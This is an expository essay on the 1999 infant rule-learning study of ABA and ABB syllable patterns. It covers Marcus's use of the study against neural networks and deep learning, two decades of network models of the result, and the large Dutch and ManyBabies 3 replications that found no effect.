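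In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) proposed that children have the machinery of symbol manipulation before they have any experience of the world. He cautioned that an ability that appears early is not necessarily innate. His example was newborns, who recognize their mother's language within days although they can't know in advance which language it will be. Infant experiments show that an ability is present by a certain age, which limits how much experience a learning theory can require. Marcus wrote that the infant results were consistent with innateness but didn't prove it, and that they were awkward for theories in which learning takes a lot of experience.

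Newborns learn a lot in days, so seven-month-olds have had considerable time to learn, and the infant finding by itself is weak evidence for innateness. Marcus also argued that if no plausible learner without built-in variables could acquire rules, then variables must be built in. But his evidence was mainly that particular networks had failed and that no alternative was known. Someone who thinks a different network could learn rules from a few months of speech can accept the infant finding without concluding that anything like a variable is innate.

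Marcus also used evidence from animals, which doesn't depend on looking times. Honeybees that have seen the sun only during part of the day can estimate its position at other times, even at night. In 1996, Dickinson and Dyer trained a network on the same problem, and it was accurate only for the times of day covered by its training. They could explain the bees' behaviour with a simple formula that combined the sun's last known position, the time elapsed and an estimate of its speed. Marcus considered this formula a rule over numerical variables. As in the infant argument, the network did not match the animal's ability to generalize beyond its experience.

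### How Marcus used the argument later

In the 2010s, networks with many layers became practical under the name deep learning, and Marcus applied the older claim about networks to them. In 2012 he wrote that deep learning would probably have difficulty acquiring abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to", the second of which is the relation in the infant task. In a 2018 critique he described deep learning as one tool among many and said other techniques would have to supplement it to reach artificial general intelligence. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022), Marcus defended his claim to have made these points before LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta. He relied on his 1998 network experiments and the 2001 book, and did not mention infants.

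Marcus based his argument about language models on their errors, not on infant studies. He called GPT-2, an early model, a "monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis", the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and wrote that so far it had failed. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that newer models had fixed many of the errors Marcus had collected. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the particular errors changed while the underlying weakness, a lack of models of the world, remained. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4 he and his collaborator Ernest Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

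A list of one model's errors is a weaker argument than the 1998 derivation, which showed that a certain network must fail regardless of its size or how long it trains. A better model can make fewer errors, as Alexander objected in his response. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and did noticeably better, and he saw no reason in Marcus's examples to expect the improvement to stop below the human level.

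Alexander also suggested that the human brain starts with pattern-matching and builds up layers of abstraction, and that formal logic arrives late and only with practice. As evidence he described the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. One man, told that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, would not conclude that the city had no camels. Pinker had thought the infant study counted against views of this kind. If the study is sound, it does count against the idea that all abstraction comes late. But Alexander's examples concern deduction, which infants don't need in order to notice that two syllables match.

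Marcus returned to infants the same year in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had argued in the magazine that systems might learn to manipulate symbols instead of having the ability built in. Marcus agreed that this was possible but thought it more likely that either symbol manipulation or some unknown basis for it was innate. He recalled two main arguments from his book, the failure of the early networks and the rule learning of infants, and complained that LeCun and Browning had addressed neither. He also wrote that infants and toddlers seem able to generalize "complex aspects of natural language and reasoning" before formal education. That is a generous description of the 1999 experiments, in which the infants only had to distinguish patterns of repeated syllables.

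The essay also sorts systems into three kinds: those that start with symbol manipulation, those that start without it but can acquire it, and those that can't acquire it even with suitable training. Marcus put the deep learning systems of 2022 in the last group, citing, for example, a model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, a weakness that later models have overcome. A seven-month-old who has learned a rule could belong to either of the other two groups, since the infant may have acquired symbol manipulation after birth. Infant looking times can't show which group an AI system belongs to, because that depends on how the system itself handles new items.

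## Could the neural networks of the time be made to learn the rule?

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus counted at least nine models of the infant results less than a year after the study appeared. Nearly all were neural networks, and most responded differently to consistent and inconsistent sequences, as the infants had. It is much less clear that any of them learned an identity rule. The computer scientists Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley later rebuilt three of the models and found the results of all three unreliable.

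Marcus had assumed a particular way of coding syllables, a particular task and a network with no relevant experience when he concluded that the simple recurrent network would fail. Each new model changed at least one of these conditions.

### A different code for the syllables

Negishi kept the prediction task and changed the input. He described each syllable by two numbers, one for vowel height and one for where in the mouth the speaker forms the consonant. Old and new syllables then activate the same units at different levels, so learning about the old ones can carry over to the new ones. The network made larger errors on the inconsistent sequences, with no training beyond the infants' familiarization sequences.

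Marcus replied that Negishi's units already worked as variables, because the network could copy whatever they held. Alhama and Zuidema found this unconvincing for recurrent networks, partly because the hidden layer would distort the copy. However, Shultz and Bale (2001), in *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences*, describe Negishi's network as having no hidden units, which would weaken that objection. Their own objection to Marcus was that the network contains only weights and activations, and nothing that looks like a rule. This is the earlier disagreement about what counts as a variable, which the simulation could not resolve.

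### More experience, or a different task

Seidenberg and Elman thought that Marcus's network had failed partly because, unlike the infants, it had no experience of speech. Elman therefore gave a simple recurrent network some experience first. He presented 50,000 syllables, drawn from a set of 120, and trained one output unit to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before. He then presented 16 ABA and 16 ABB sequences and trained a second output unit to give 0 for ABA and 1 for ABB. Finally, he tested the network on the syllables from the second infant experiment:

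| Test sequence | Pattern | Target | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ba po ba | ABA | 0 | 0.004 |
| ko ga ko | ABA | 0 | 0.008 |
| ba po po | ABB | 1 | 0.853 |
| ko ga ga | ABB | 1 | 0.622 |

Marcus objected that the rule was in the teaching signal. To train the first unit, something outside the network had to apply the rule "if x equals y, output 1, otherwise output 0" to every pair of syllables. He wrote that Seidenberg and Elman had only hidden the rule. They answered that the form of the feedback does not determine what a network learns from it. The network still worked by adjusting weights in response to similarities between stimuli, which a rule is supposed to ignore. Marcus then agreed that the network itself did not implement a rule, but maintained that the teacher did, and that the system as a whole therefore contained one.

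Seidenberg and Elman were right about the network. It could in principle have matched the teaching signal by memorizing what each of the 120 syllables sounds like when repeated. But the signal is a serious problem if the model is supposed to explain infants, since nobody tells infants thousands of times whether two syllables match. The network was also trained on both patterns with labels, whereas each infant heard one pattern without any. Seidenberg and Elman said they had not meant to explain how babies acquire the information, only to show that it would be enough if babies had it.

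The simulation does not contradict Marcus's derivation either. The four test syllables were among the 120, so the network had already been trained on sameness with those syllables.

Vilcu and Hadley (2001), in *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks*, tested how often Elman's method works. They trained 64 networks from different random starting weights and called a network successful if all four test outputs fell within 0.3 of their targets. Elman's network would have failed because one of its outputs was 0.622, so they added a looser criterion that it could pass. With the best settings they found, 15 of the 64 networks passed the strict criterion and 23 passed the looser one. When they designed the syllable codes by hand so that test syllables were about as similar to training syllables as the training syllables were to each other, 40 of 64 passed the strict criterion.

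Vilcu and Hadley also tried codes that did not overlap at all, and 8 of 128 networks (6.25%) passed. They considered this better than chance, because four outputs scattered evenly between 0 and 1 would all land in the right range less than 1% of the time. But training pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, and a network that sorted the four sequences at random with such outputs would get them all right one time in 16, which is also 6.25%. When they used 30 test sequences, too many to get right by luck, none of the 128 networks passed. They also tried the slightly longer patterns ABCA and ABCB, and none of 64 networks succeeded.

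Christiansen and Curtin used a network that had already learned to find word boundaries in speech addressed to children. They reported that it was better at picking out the words in inconsistent sequences (80% against 75%), which might make those sequences stand out to an infant, but they gave no test of whether the difference could be chance. Marcus also pointed out that the infants had heard a quarter-second pause between syllables, so they had no boundaries to find.

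As further evidence, Christiansen and Curtin showed that a statistical procedure could separate the two patterns using the network's internal states. Marcus replied that this was almost guaranteed. The test had only four distinct sequences, and the network represented each with 80 numbers, so some combination of those numbers would nearly always separate the two patterns.

Altmann tried a third kind of experience in 2002. He first trained networks to predict the next word in 10,000 simple artificial sentences. He then gave them the infants' sequences, and they predicted the consistent test sequences better. Vilcu and Hadley suggested that the sentences had contained runs resembling ABA and ABB, so the later training only had to shift the networks towards one of two patterns they had already learned.

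### Freezing part of the network

In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, Altmann and Dienes added a layer between the input and hidden layers and gave the test syllables their own input and output units, which were not used in training. Before the test, they froze the weights leading into the hidden layer and let the others keep changing. Those frozen weights held what the network had learned about order. The network could then learn the new syllables as stand-ins for the old ones, which should be easier if the sequences follow the same pattern. After ten passes over each test sequence, the network's predictions were closer to the correct syllables for consistent sequences than for inconsistent ones.

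This result depended on how Altmann and Dienes read the output. They measured how far the whole set of output activations was from the correct one. Marcus instead used the more usual method of taking the most active unit as the network's prediction, and found that the network alternated between ABA and ABB. He also objected that something outside the network had to decide which weights to freeze and when. Alhama and Zuidema agreed, and added that the model marked the start and end of each sequence with different signals, whereas the infants heard only one silence between sequences.

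Marcus nevertheless concluded from his own pilot tests that the advantage for consistent sequences was probably real. He accepted that the model could also explain the 1999 results, but rejected it because infants in his follow-up experiment with "fe wo fe" did not behave as it predicted. Vilcu and Hadley (2003), in *Two Apparent “Counterexamples” To Marcus*, could not reproduce the advantage with the same settings. After ABA training, the error was 0.84 on consistent sequences and 0.85 on inconsistent ones. After ABB training, it was 0.87 and 0.85, respectively. The error was slightly higher on ABB sequences whichever pattern the networks had been trained on.

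### Presenting the whole sequence at once

Thomas Shultz dropped the prediction task in *Rule learning by Habituation can be Simulated in Neural Networks* (1999). His network received all three syllables together and had to reproduce them at its output, using a few hidden units that the learning algorithm added as needed. He treated the remaining error as a measure of the infant's interest, reasoning that a sequence the network reproduces badly still needs attention. This suits the infant task better than prediction does, since habituation is usually described as building a representation of a familiar stimulus.

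In the first version, Shultz gave each syllable an arbitrary number, odd for A syllables and even for B syllables. He and Alan Bale later replaced this with a scale of sonority, which is how vowel-like a sound is. The scale runs from −6 for consonants such as "t" to 6 for vowels such as "a", so "ga ti ga" becomes −5, 6, −6, 4, −5, 6. They ran 16 networks per experiment, the same as the number of infants, and in all three experiments the networks' error was larger for inconsistent sequences.

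Vilcu and Hadley obtained similar results with 32 networks per experiment. They then changed one consonant in one test sequence of each experiment, turning "wo fe fe" into "vo fe fe" in the first and "ba po ba" into "ma po ma" in the second. The new sounds were within the range of the training sounds, but the difference reversed each time:

| Experiment | Shultz and Bale, consistent / inconsistent | Vilcu and Hadley, same syllables | Vilcu and Hadley, one consonant changed |
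|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ABA, ABB) | 8.2 / 14.5 | 8.32 / 16.12 | 8.83 / 8.46 |
| 2 (ABA, ABB) | 13.1 / 15.8 | 13.92 / 14.33 | 14.56 / 13.83 |
| 3 (AAB, ABB) | 12.9 / 15.3 | 13.63 / 15.05 | 14.71 / 14.57 |

The numbers are the networks' average errors. The sonority scale also gives "ba" and "ga" the same code, and does the same for "ko" and "po", so the original second and third simulations tested the networks on only two distinct new syllables.

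To find out what the networks had learned instead, Vilcu and Hadley trained some on ABA sequences in which the middle number was always the highest, such as 1 2 1. The networks' average error was only 1.21 on new sequences of the same shape, such as 6 7 6. It was higher on ABA sequences that dipped in the middle, such as 7 6 7 (4.55), than on ABB sequences such as 7 6 6 (3.29). Vilcu and Hadley concluded that the networks recognized numerical shapes and had not learned the pattern.

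These tests also count against Marcus's account. He had explained Shultz's success, like Negishi's, by treating the unit for each position as a variable that the network copies. A network that copied its input would work the same whether the middle number was high or low. Alhama and Zuidema report that a further analysis by Vilcu and Hadley found no such copying.

Shultz and Bale (2006) defended the model in *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms*. They argued that the networks learn to detect that the repeated words are nearly identical, use this to tell the patterns apart, and generalize inside and outside the range of the training sounds. Near-identity would be something between a rule and a stored shape. Nobody knows whether infants would have done better than the networks on the altered tests. Vilcu and Hadley thought it credible that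 infants would still notice the pattern in "ma po ma", but they had no infant data.

Shultz and Bale's 2001 paper contains a better way to decide between the accounts. Their networks had an error of 3.95 per sequence on new sequences with the familiar pattern, compared with 0.48 on their training sequences. A learner that applies a rule to any syllable should treat both kinds of sequence alike. The 1999 study could not test this because its procedure changed between familiarization and test.

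*Artificial grammar learning by infants* (Sirois, Buckingham and Shultz, 2000) used a network whose units were all connected to each other. The network received the three syllables one after another, and activity from the earlier ones faded as the later ones arrived. It needed more presentations to learn inconsistent test sequences than consistent ones. The researchers therefore argued that perception explained the infants' behaviour better than rule learning did. But the network had a separate group of units for each of the three positions, so Alhama and Zuidema doubted that it could easily handle sequences of varying length.

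### Building in a repetition detector

The remaining networks had a built-in way of comparing syllables. Gasser and Colunga, in *Pattern Learning in Infants and Neural Networks*, define a pattern's regularity by the relations between its elements. Their network had units that responded to sameness or difference between two positions, and training only had to strengthen the right ones. Shastri and Chang's network had a unit for each position and a teaching signal that showed where each syllable occurred. While the network processed the "le" in "le di le", the signal activated the units for both the first and third positions. Shastri and Chang offered the model as a way for a brain to implement rules, and Marcus welcomed it as one.

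Dominey and Ramus made the most informative comparison, because they tested two versions of one network. The plain version did not reproduce the infants' results. The network succeeded after they added a memory for the last five syllables and a component that checked whether the current syllable matched any of them. This supports Marcus's view that a learner needs some operation that works on any syllable. It is weaker evidence that a learner needs a general mechanism for variables, because they added only a memory and a test for sameness.

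### One literature, two scores

Marcus and his opponents tallied largely the same models and reached opposite conclusions. Marcus listed nine in *Relations between Variables* and judged that only the five that applied an operation to every possible syllable could reproduce the infant results. Shultz and Bale listed eight, all of which could distinguish the two kinds of sequence. They classified six as ordinary networks without rules or variables and concluded that the infant data did not require rules.

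Much of the difference comes from how the two sides classified three networks, by Negishi, Elman and Shultz. Marcus thought all three succeeded by relying on variables, in Elman's case because of the teacher used to train it, while Shultz and Bale thought they succeeded without variables. More simulations could not have settled this, because both sides agreed on how the networks were built.

Alhama and Zuidema's review came out in 2019, when there were over a dozen models to compare. They noted that even networks without explicit symbols had shown some success with the infant results, but concluded that the debate remained unsettled. They also found that the models could not be compared quantitatively, because nearly every modeller had defined success differently:

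| Model | What counted as matching the infants |
|---|---|
| Negishi | Larger prediction error on inconsistent sequences |
| Seidenberg and Elman | One output unit near 0 for ABA and near 1 for ABB |
| Christiansen and Curtin | Better detection of word boundaries in inconsistent sequences |
| Altmann and Dienes | Predictions closer to the correct syllable for consistent sequences |
| Shultz and Bale | Larger error in reproducing inconsistent sequences |
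| Sirois and colleagues | More presentations needed to learn inconsistent sequences |
| Shastri and Chang | Smaller error in the position units for consistent sequences |
| Gasser and Colunga | Stronger activity in sameness and difference units for consistent sequences |
| Dominey and Ramus | Faster activation of the correct output for consistent sequences |

Alhama and Zuidema's second complaint was that most of these measures show only that a model can tell two kinds of sequence apart, not that it has learned the rule and can complete "wo fe" correctly. The infant experiments have the same limitation, since looking times cannot show whether an infant expected "wo" or merely found one sequence odder than another. Alhama and Zuidema recommended testing models on both abilities, and suggested looking for experiments that could show more exactly what infants learn.

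They also listed features of the infants' experience that the models had mostly left out. Infants heard each familiarization sequence three times, while Shultz and Bale's networks went through the set about 50 to 100 times on average. Infants heard continuous sound, while the networks received syllables or phonemes that the modeller had already separated. Some later work has addressed the difference in input, including *Exploring Abstract Pattern Representation in The Brain and Non symbolic Neural Networks* (2023), which trained networks on representations of the sound itself.

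Another gap was the question of why a learner would choose one rule over another. "Ga ti ga" fits ABA, but it also fits "any three syllables". Frank and Tenenbaum addressed this in 2011 with a symbolic model that assigns probabilities to rules. It assumes that each rule produces all the sequences it allows equally often:

probability of a sequence under a rule = 1 / number of sequences the rule allows

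With eight syllables, ABA allows 64 sequences (counting those where A and B are the same) and "any three syllables" allows 512. Each ABA sequence is therefore eight times as probable under the narrower rule, and after three of them the ratio is 512 to 1. The model explains why a learner would settle on ABA, but it doesn't explain where the identity relation comes from, because Frank and Tenenbaum included it among the relations available to the model.

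Endress disputed the assumption. He played people ABB sequences of spoken syllables, then had them choose between ABB sequences of monkey calls and AAB sequences of speech. They preferred the speech, which fits only the broader rule. Frank answered that the participants might just prefer speech to monkey calls.

### Two decades of modelling 48 infants

All of these models aimed to reproduce the same three 1999 experiments, each with 16 infants. Most had to match only the direction of one difference in each experiment. A model that favoured one kind of sequence at random in each experiment would match all three directions one time in eight. Modellers could also choose the code, the task, the number of training passes and the measure of success, and Altmann and Dienes's network passed or failed depending on that measure. Reproducing the 1999 results was therefore weak evidence that a model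 worked the way infants do.

Some modellers tried to match finer details than the data could support. Shultz and Bale were pleased that 8 of 120 networks (6.7%) preferred the consistent sequences, because 2 of the 48 infants (4.2%) had done so. With only 48 infants, the true rate among infants could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The simulations were more useful when they led to a new experiment, as when Marcus and Bandi Rao tested infants on "fe wo fe". Similarly, Vilcu and Hadley suggested in 2001 testing infants on the patterns ABCA and ABCB, because their networks could not learn them.

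Modelling could not show whether the 1999 looking times were typical of infants. That would have required testing many more babies. In 2019, Alhama and Zuidema wrote that the results had not always been easy to replicate and mentioned unpublished experiments with other syllables that had found no effect.

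## Does the infant finding replicate?

Two large replications did not find the 1999 effect. Geambașu and colleagues played the original syllables to 96 seven-month-olds in the Netherlands, and Visser and colleagues played new syllables to infants in 30 laboratories. In both studies, infants looked about equally long at sequences that followed the familiar pattern and sequences that broke it. The reason the 1999 infants behaved differently is less clear.

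### Early signs of trouble

According to Geambașu and colleagues, the psychologist LouAnn Gerken reported in a 2006 footnote that she had not obtained the 1999 result in a pilot study with seven-month-olds. She had compared AAB and ABB using the full set of familiarization sequences. Her infants tended to look longer at ABB overall, whereas all 16 infants in that comparison in 1999 had looked longer at the inconsistent sequences.

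Gerken then switched to nine-month-olds, the patterns AAB and ABA, and only four familiarization sequences. These infants generalized ABA when the four sequences used different syllables throughout, as in "le di le" and "wi je wi". They did not generalize it when all four had "di" in the middle, perhaps because "di comes second" then described the sequences equally well. The infants who succeeded looked longer at the familiar pattern, the opposite of the 1999 preference. Visser and colleagues list this study among those that agree with the original, but it differed from it in the infants' age, the number of sequences and the direction of the preference.

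Andreea Geambașu had similar trouble in the experiments for a dissertation, *Simple rule learning is not simple* (2018). In some, six- and nine-month-olds heard birdsong or recorded Dutch syllables. Another stayed close to the original second experiment, with seven-month-olds, the head-turn procedure and synthesized Dutch syllables. None of these experiments produced the effect. The infants preferred sequences with an immediate repetition (AAB or ABB), whichever pattern they had heard first. Geambașu said in Medical Xpress' *Researchers debunk earlier study* (2022) that years of attempts with different stimuli had "never found anything".

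Few people outside the field would have noticed a footnote and a dissertation. Nobody published an exact replication for more than twenty years, and during that time the finding went into textbooks.

### The original syllables, with 96 infants

Geambașu and colleagues repeated the second of the 1999 experiments, which compared ABA with ABB and controlled for voicing. They used the original sound files with Marcus's permission, and a journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data. Four Dutch laboratories tested 114 infants in 2021 and kept the data from 96, six times as many infants as in the original experiment. Most of the other 18 had become too fussy to continue.

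The infants looked at the consistent sequences for an average of 6.52 seconds and at the inconsistent ones for 6.60 seconds. The original 1999 study found a gap of 1.75 seconds with the same test syllables. According to the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true gap is between −0.69 and 0.84 seconds, so a gap as large as the original is very unlikely in infants like these.

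The data cannot exclude a smaller effect. An effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the average in the later literature, would be a gap of about 0.6 seconds here, which is inside that range. The Bayes factor was about 3 in favour of no effect, which is conventionally the minimum for moderate evidence. It fell to 1.7 in an exploratory analysis that let the effect change during the test. Geambașu and colleagues concluded they had evidence that their infants could not use algebraic rules. That conclusion is too strong for a Bayes factor of 3, and a looking-time study cannot show that infants lack an ability.

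The researchers also discovered technical errors in two of the laboratories after they had finished collecting data:

| Laboratory | Infants | Consistent | Inconsistent | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 22 | 5.22 s | 4.84 s | None reported |
| Leiden | 20 | 7.89 s | 8.42 s | Equipment lost the last three trials of the 10 infants who had heard ABA |
| Nijmegen | 17 | 8.35 s | 7.80 s | Test sequences did not come in random order |
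| Utrecht | 37 | 5.72 s | 6.12 s | None reported |
| All | 96 | 6.52 s | 6.60 s | |

These errors probably did not hide an effect. If we use only the 59 infants in Amsterdam and Utrecht, the average gap is 0.11 seconds instead of 0.08. Two laboratories found a small difference in one direction and two found one in the other. The largest difference, in Nijmegen, was less than a third of the original gap.

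### ManyBabies 3

The Dutch study did not settle whether a smaller effect exists or whether infants would do better with sounds from their own language. ManyBabies 3 addressed both questions. Visser and colleagues call it a conceptual replication because it kept the two patterns and the two minutes of familiarization but changed the syllables and included more kinds of infants and methods.

They changed the syllables after analysing the original recordings. Some of the original sounds were specific to English, and the syllables ranged from 217 to 415 milliseconds long. "Le" and "li" sounded very similar, so "le li le" was close to one syllable repeated three times. In 11 of the 16 familiarization sequences, the A and B syllables shared a vowel, a consonant or both, which makes the pattern harder to hear.

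For the new set, a man recorded syllables whose sounds occur in many languages. The researchers edited them to about the same length, loudness and pitch. Within a sequence, the A and B syllables never shared a vowel or a consonant. During familiarization, infants heard sequences such as "fe ka fe" or "fe ka ka". In the test, they heard "lo ni lo", "lo ni ni", "ti so ti" and "ti so so". No consonant or vowel in the test had occurred in familiarization, so infants could not distinguish the test patterns by recognizing familiar sounds.

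Visser and colleagues also checked that they would have enough infants. They simulated 1,000 studies of 400 infants each, with a true effect of only 0.1 standard deviations, and their analysis detected the effect in 92.8% of them. Between January 2023 and March 2024, 30 laboratories in 16 countries tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, whose families spoke 33 main languages. One laboratory contributed two samples, for a total of 31. The analysis team wrote its code on data with scrambled condition labels, so nobody could adjust the analysis to suit the result.

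After exclusions, 650 infants remained. They completed an average of 10.7 of the 12 test trials. The main reasons for exclusion were experimenter error, equipment failure, too few usable trials, and a mistake at one laboratory that doubled the familiarization time. Two samples lost more than half of their infants to exclusions, which suggests that not every laboratory ran the procedure smoothly.

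The infants in ManyBabies 3 showed no preference. The table compares this result with those of the second 1999 experiment and the Dutch replication. The looking times for ManyBabies 3 are plain averages over the 12 test trials.

| Study | Infants analysed | Syllables | Consistent | Inconsistent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, second experiment | 16 | Original | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | +31% |
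| Geambașu and colleagues | 96 | Original | 6.52 s | 6.60 s | +1% |
| Visser and colleagues | 650 | New | 6.03 s | 6.07 s | +1% |

Visser and colleagues analysed the logarithm of looking time, so their estimate can be read as a percentage difference. The estimated difference was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.02. On average, then, infants looked at the inconsistent sequences for somewhere between 2% less and 3% more time than at the consistent ones. Even a 3% difference would be about a tenth of the 1999 difference.

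They also report a Bayes factor of 29.72 in favour of no effect, which they describe as strong evidence. This number deserves less attention than the interval because it depends on the alternative hypothesis. The software's default settings treated every possible effect, however large, as equally plausible under that hypothesis, which favours the finding of no effect. With an alternative hypothesis of differences around 5% in either direction, their estimate and its margin of error give a Bayes factor of roughly 4. The interval does not depend on this choice, and it rules out any average difference of more than a few per cent.

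Visser and colleagues looked for the effect in several other places:

- **Age, language and method.** They had predicted stronger learning in older infants and with the head-turn procedure. They found neither, and exposure to several languages made no difference.
- **The original population.** They picked out the 19 seven-month-olds who were learning English and had taken the head-turn test. These infants showed no significant preference either (p = 0.51).
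- **Longer familiarization.** The 31 infants who mistakenly heard four minutes of speech instead of two showed no significant preference.
- **Early trials.** An effect might fade during the test, but the first four trials showed none.
- **Stricter data rules.** The result stayed the same when the researchers required longer looks or more completed trials.

The subgroups are much less informative than the whole sample. A group of 19 would detect an effect of 0.76 standard deviations of the infants' difference scores about 88% of the time, but an effect of 0.25 only about 18% of the time. The English-learning infants' results are therefore evidence against the original effect size and provide little evidence for or against a modest effect.

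The difference was significant in only one of the 31 samples, a group of 15 infants in Italy. We should expect this if there is no effect, because about one or two samples in 31 will reach significance by chance. The samples also varied no more than chance would predict. If a few laboratories had found the right conditions for learning, their results should have stood out.

*Brief Report* describes a follow-up in which 86 of the infants took an eye-tracking version of the same task twice, at 5 to 12 months and again six months later, at 11 to 18 months. The researchers found no evidence of rule learning at either age, even though many of the children would have started to understand and say words by the second test. They also found only very weak evidence that an infant who preferred one kind of sequence the first time would prefer it again.

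### Could the 1999 result have been luck?

In each of three experiments, at least 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sequences. If infants had no preference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 57 billion, so luck alone cannot explain the result. Neither can publication bias, because no realistic number of unpublished attempts would produce such a run by chance.

If the 1999 infants had no preference, something systematic must have produced their looking times. Marcus and colleagues excluded infants who became fussy early in the test and did not report how many, but this rule would not explain the result by itself. To turn an even split into 46 of 48 infants with the same preference, they would have had to drop about as many infants as they kept, nearly all with the opposite preference. Neither Geambașu and colleagues nor Visser and colleagues identify any other flaw in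 the original procedure that could have created the effect.

The infants themselves may have changed. Visser and colleagues note that the studies are more than two decades apart and that infants' social and linguistic surroundings have changed in that time. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it is not obvious which change would remove a preference this strong.

That leaves the possibility that the 1999 infants did learn the pattern, under conditions that the replications did not reproduce. This would explain the original data without assuming that anyone made a mistake, but the effect would then depend on details that were not supposed to matter.

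### English syllables and other stimuli

Geambașu and colleagues suggest that English-like syllables may have distracted Dutch infants. If the sounds were unfamiliar, two minutes may not have been long enough for the infants to notice the pattern behind the individual syllables, and both kinds of test sequence would have been equally interesting to them. One of the researchers, Claartje Levelt, made the same suggestion in the Medical Xpress interview and gave it as a reason for using more international sounds in ManyBabies 3.

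The effect still did not appear after Visser and colleagues made that change. Geambașu's earlier experiments with Dutch syllables and Dutch infants had also failed to find it. The explanation can still be right only if infants must both be learning English and hear the original syllables to show the effect. Neither replication tested that combination, since the Dutch infants heard the original syllables and the English-learning infants in ManyBabies 3 heard the new ones. A laboratory in the United States could test it with about 130 seven-month-olds, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25.

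More broadly, the new syllables may have been unsuitable for some other reason. The psychologist Michael Frank made the general point in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), about a sister project that studied whether infants prefer helpful characters. That project tested about 1,000 babies but used only one set of displays. Frank wrote that the original finding might be a false positive, or that researchers might not know how to produce the effect reliably, and he thought neither explanation should be ruled out. He also cited an analysis by Holzmeister and colleagues of other multi-lab studies, in which results depended little on who took part and a lot on the procedure.

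All 31 samples in ManyBabies 3 used the same recordings, so testing more infants would not have revealed a problem with them. The researchers flattened the pitch and equalized the length of every syllable, which may be a problem because the speech, though natural in origin, probably sounded monotonous. Visser and colleagues reply that other studies controlled these properties and still reported rule learning. They also argue that their syllables were easier to tell apart than the originals and no less meaningful.

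Frank's point is weaker for rule learning as a whole, because researchers have used several sets of stimuli. Replications failed with the original syllables in Dutch infants, with the international syllables in 16 countries, and with synthesized and recorded Dutch syllables in the earlier experiments. These sets resemble one another, and the same few researchers were involved in most of this work, so the stimuli are not a random sample of everything infants might learn from. But one unlucky choice of sounds probably doesn't explain all the failures.

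The stimulus explanation also weakens the theory the finding was meant to support. Visser and colleagues point out that a rule such as ABA should work for any A and B an infant can tell apart. Marcus described the infants' knowledge this way and contrasted it with networks that generalize only to items like those they were trained on. If infants succeed with some syllables and fail with others they can hear equally well, their generalization also depends on the particular items.

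A defender could answer that the rule is abstract but infants only bother to learn it from interesting material, just as an adult who ignores a dull lecture may still be able to follow it. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about what infants can do in favourable conditions. Researchers would have to specify those conditions before testing it, because otherwise they could blame any failure on dull stimuli.

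### Could looking times hide what infants learned?

Looking times are noisy, which McMillan and colleagues see as a problem for studies that try to predict how individual infants will develop. The noise matters less here because random errors average out over 650 infants and should not hide an effect of ordinary size.

The procedure in ManyBabies 3 was, however, sensitive enough to detect habituation in the same infants. Their looking times fell steadily over the 12 trials, from between 7 and 8 seconds in the first to about 5 in the last, as expected if they were losing interest.

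Noise might also hide learning if the infants' preferences pointed in opposite directions. If every infant learned the pattern, but half then preferred the novel pattern and half the familiar one, the group average would be zero. This is a real possibility, because *ManyBabies 5* describes the causes of these preferences as poorly understood, and Gerken's nine-month-olds did prefer the familiar pattern.

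Under the Hunter and Ames model, the difference between the two kinds of sequence should change with age. Visser and colleagues found no such change between 5 and 12 months. Longer familiarization should also shift infants towards novelty, but the infants who heard four minutes of speech showed no significant preference. Evidence from 31 infants is weak, though. The follow-up with 86 infants cannot settle the question either, because an infant might prefer the familiar pattern at 8 months and the novel one at 14 months.

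The main analysis could not directly detect opposite preferences in different infants. Visser and colleagues had planned to estimate a separate preference for each infant, but the fuller versions of their model failed to converge (the software could not find a stable solution), so they had to simplify it. Opposite preferences could therefore still have cancelled out, but they would have had to balance almost exactly, across three methods and a seven-month age range, to leave an average difference this close to zero.

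Given the null results, looking times also no longer show a difference between infants and the simple recurrent network. Marcus rejected that network in 1999 because it made similar errors on "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while infants looked longer at one of them. In the replications, infants also treat the two kinds of sequence alike. On these data, the network matches infants better than the models that other researchers built to reproduce the effect, although a network that had learned nothing would match them equally well.

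### Evidence from newborn brains

The clearest positive evidence from another method comes from a 2008 study by Judit Gervain and colleagues, who used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a technique that uses light to track blood flow in the brain. Pasquini, in a thesis on the same ability, reports that the brains of three-day-old infants responded differently to ABB words such as "mubaba" and "penana" than to ABC words such as "mubage" and "penaku", in which all three syllables differ. Their responses to ABA and ABC words did not differ.

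This study avoids the problem of interpreting a preference, because newborns cannot choose where to look in a head-turn experiment. It suggests that infants detect an immediate repetition from birth, whatever the syllable. That fits the repetition detector McClelland and Plaut proposed, which already contains a rule by Marcus's definition. However, newborns can tell "mubaba" from "mubage" without having learned a pattern from earlier examples. The stronger claim in the 1999 study was that two minutes of experience determined what infants found surprising afterwards.

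Both results can therefore be true. Infants in ManyBabies 3 may well have heard that "lo ni ni" contains an immediate repetition and "lo ni lo" does not, even though two minutes of hearing one pattern did not change which sequence interested them more. If infants always preferred repetition, as those in Geambașu's earlier work did, ManyBabies 3 might have found longer looks at ABB. The analysis found no significant preference for ABB, but the Bayes factor against one was only about 2, so the data are weak evidence either way.

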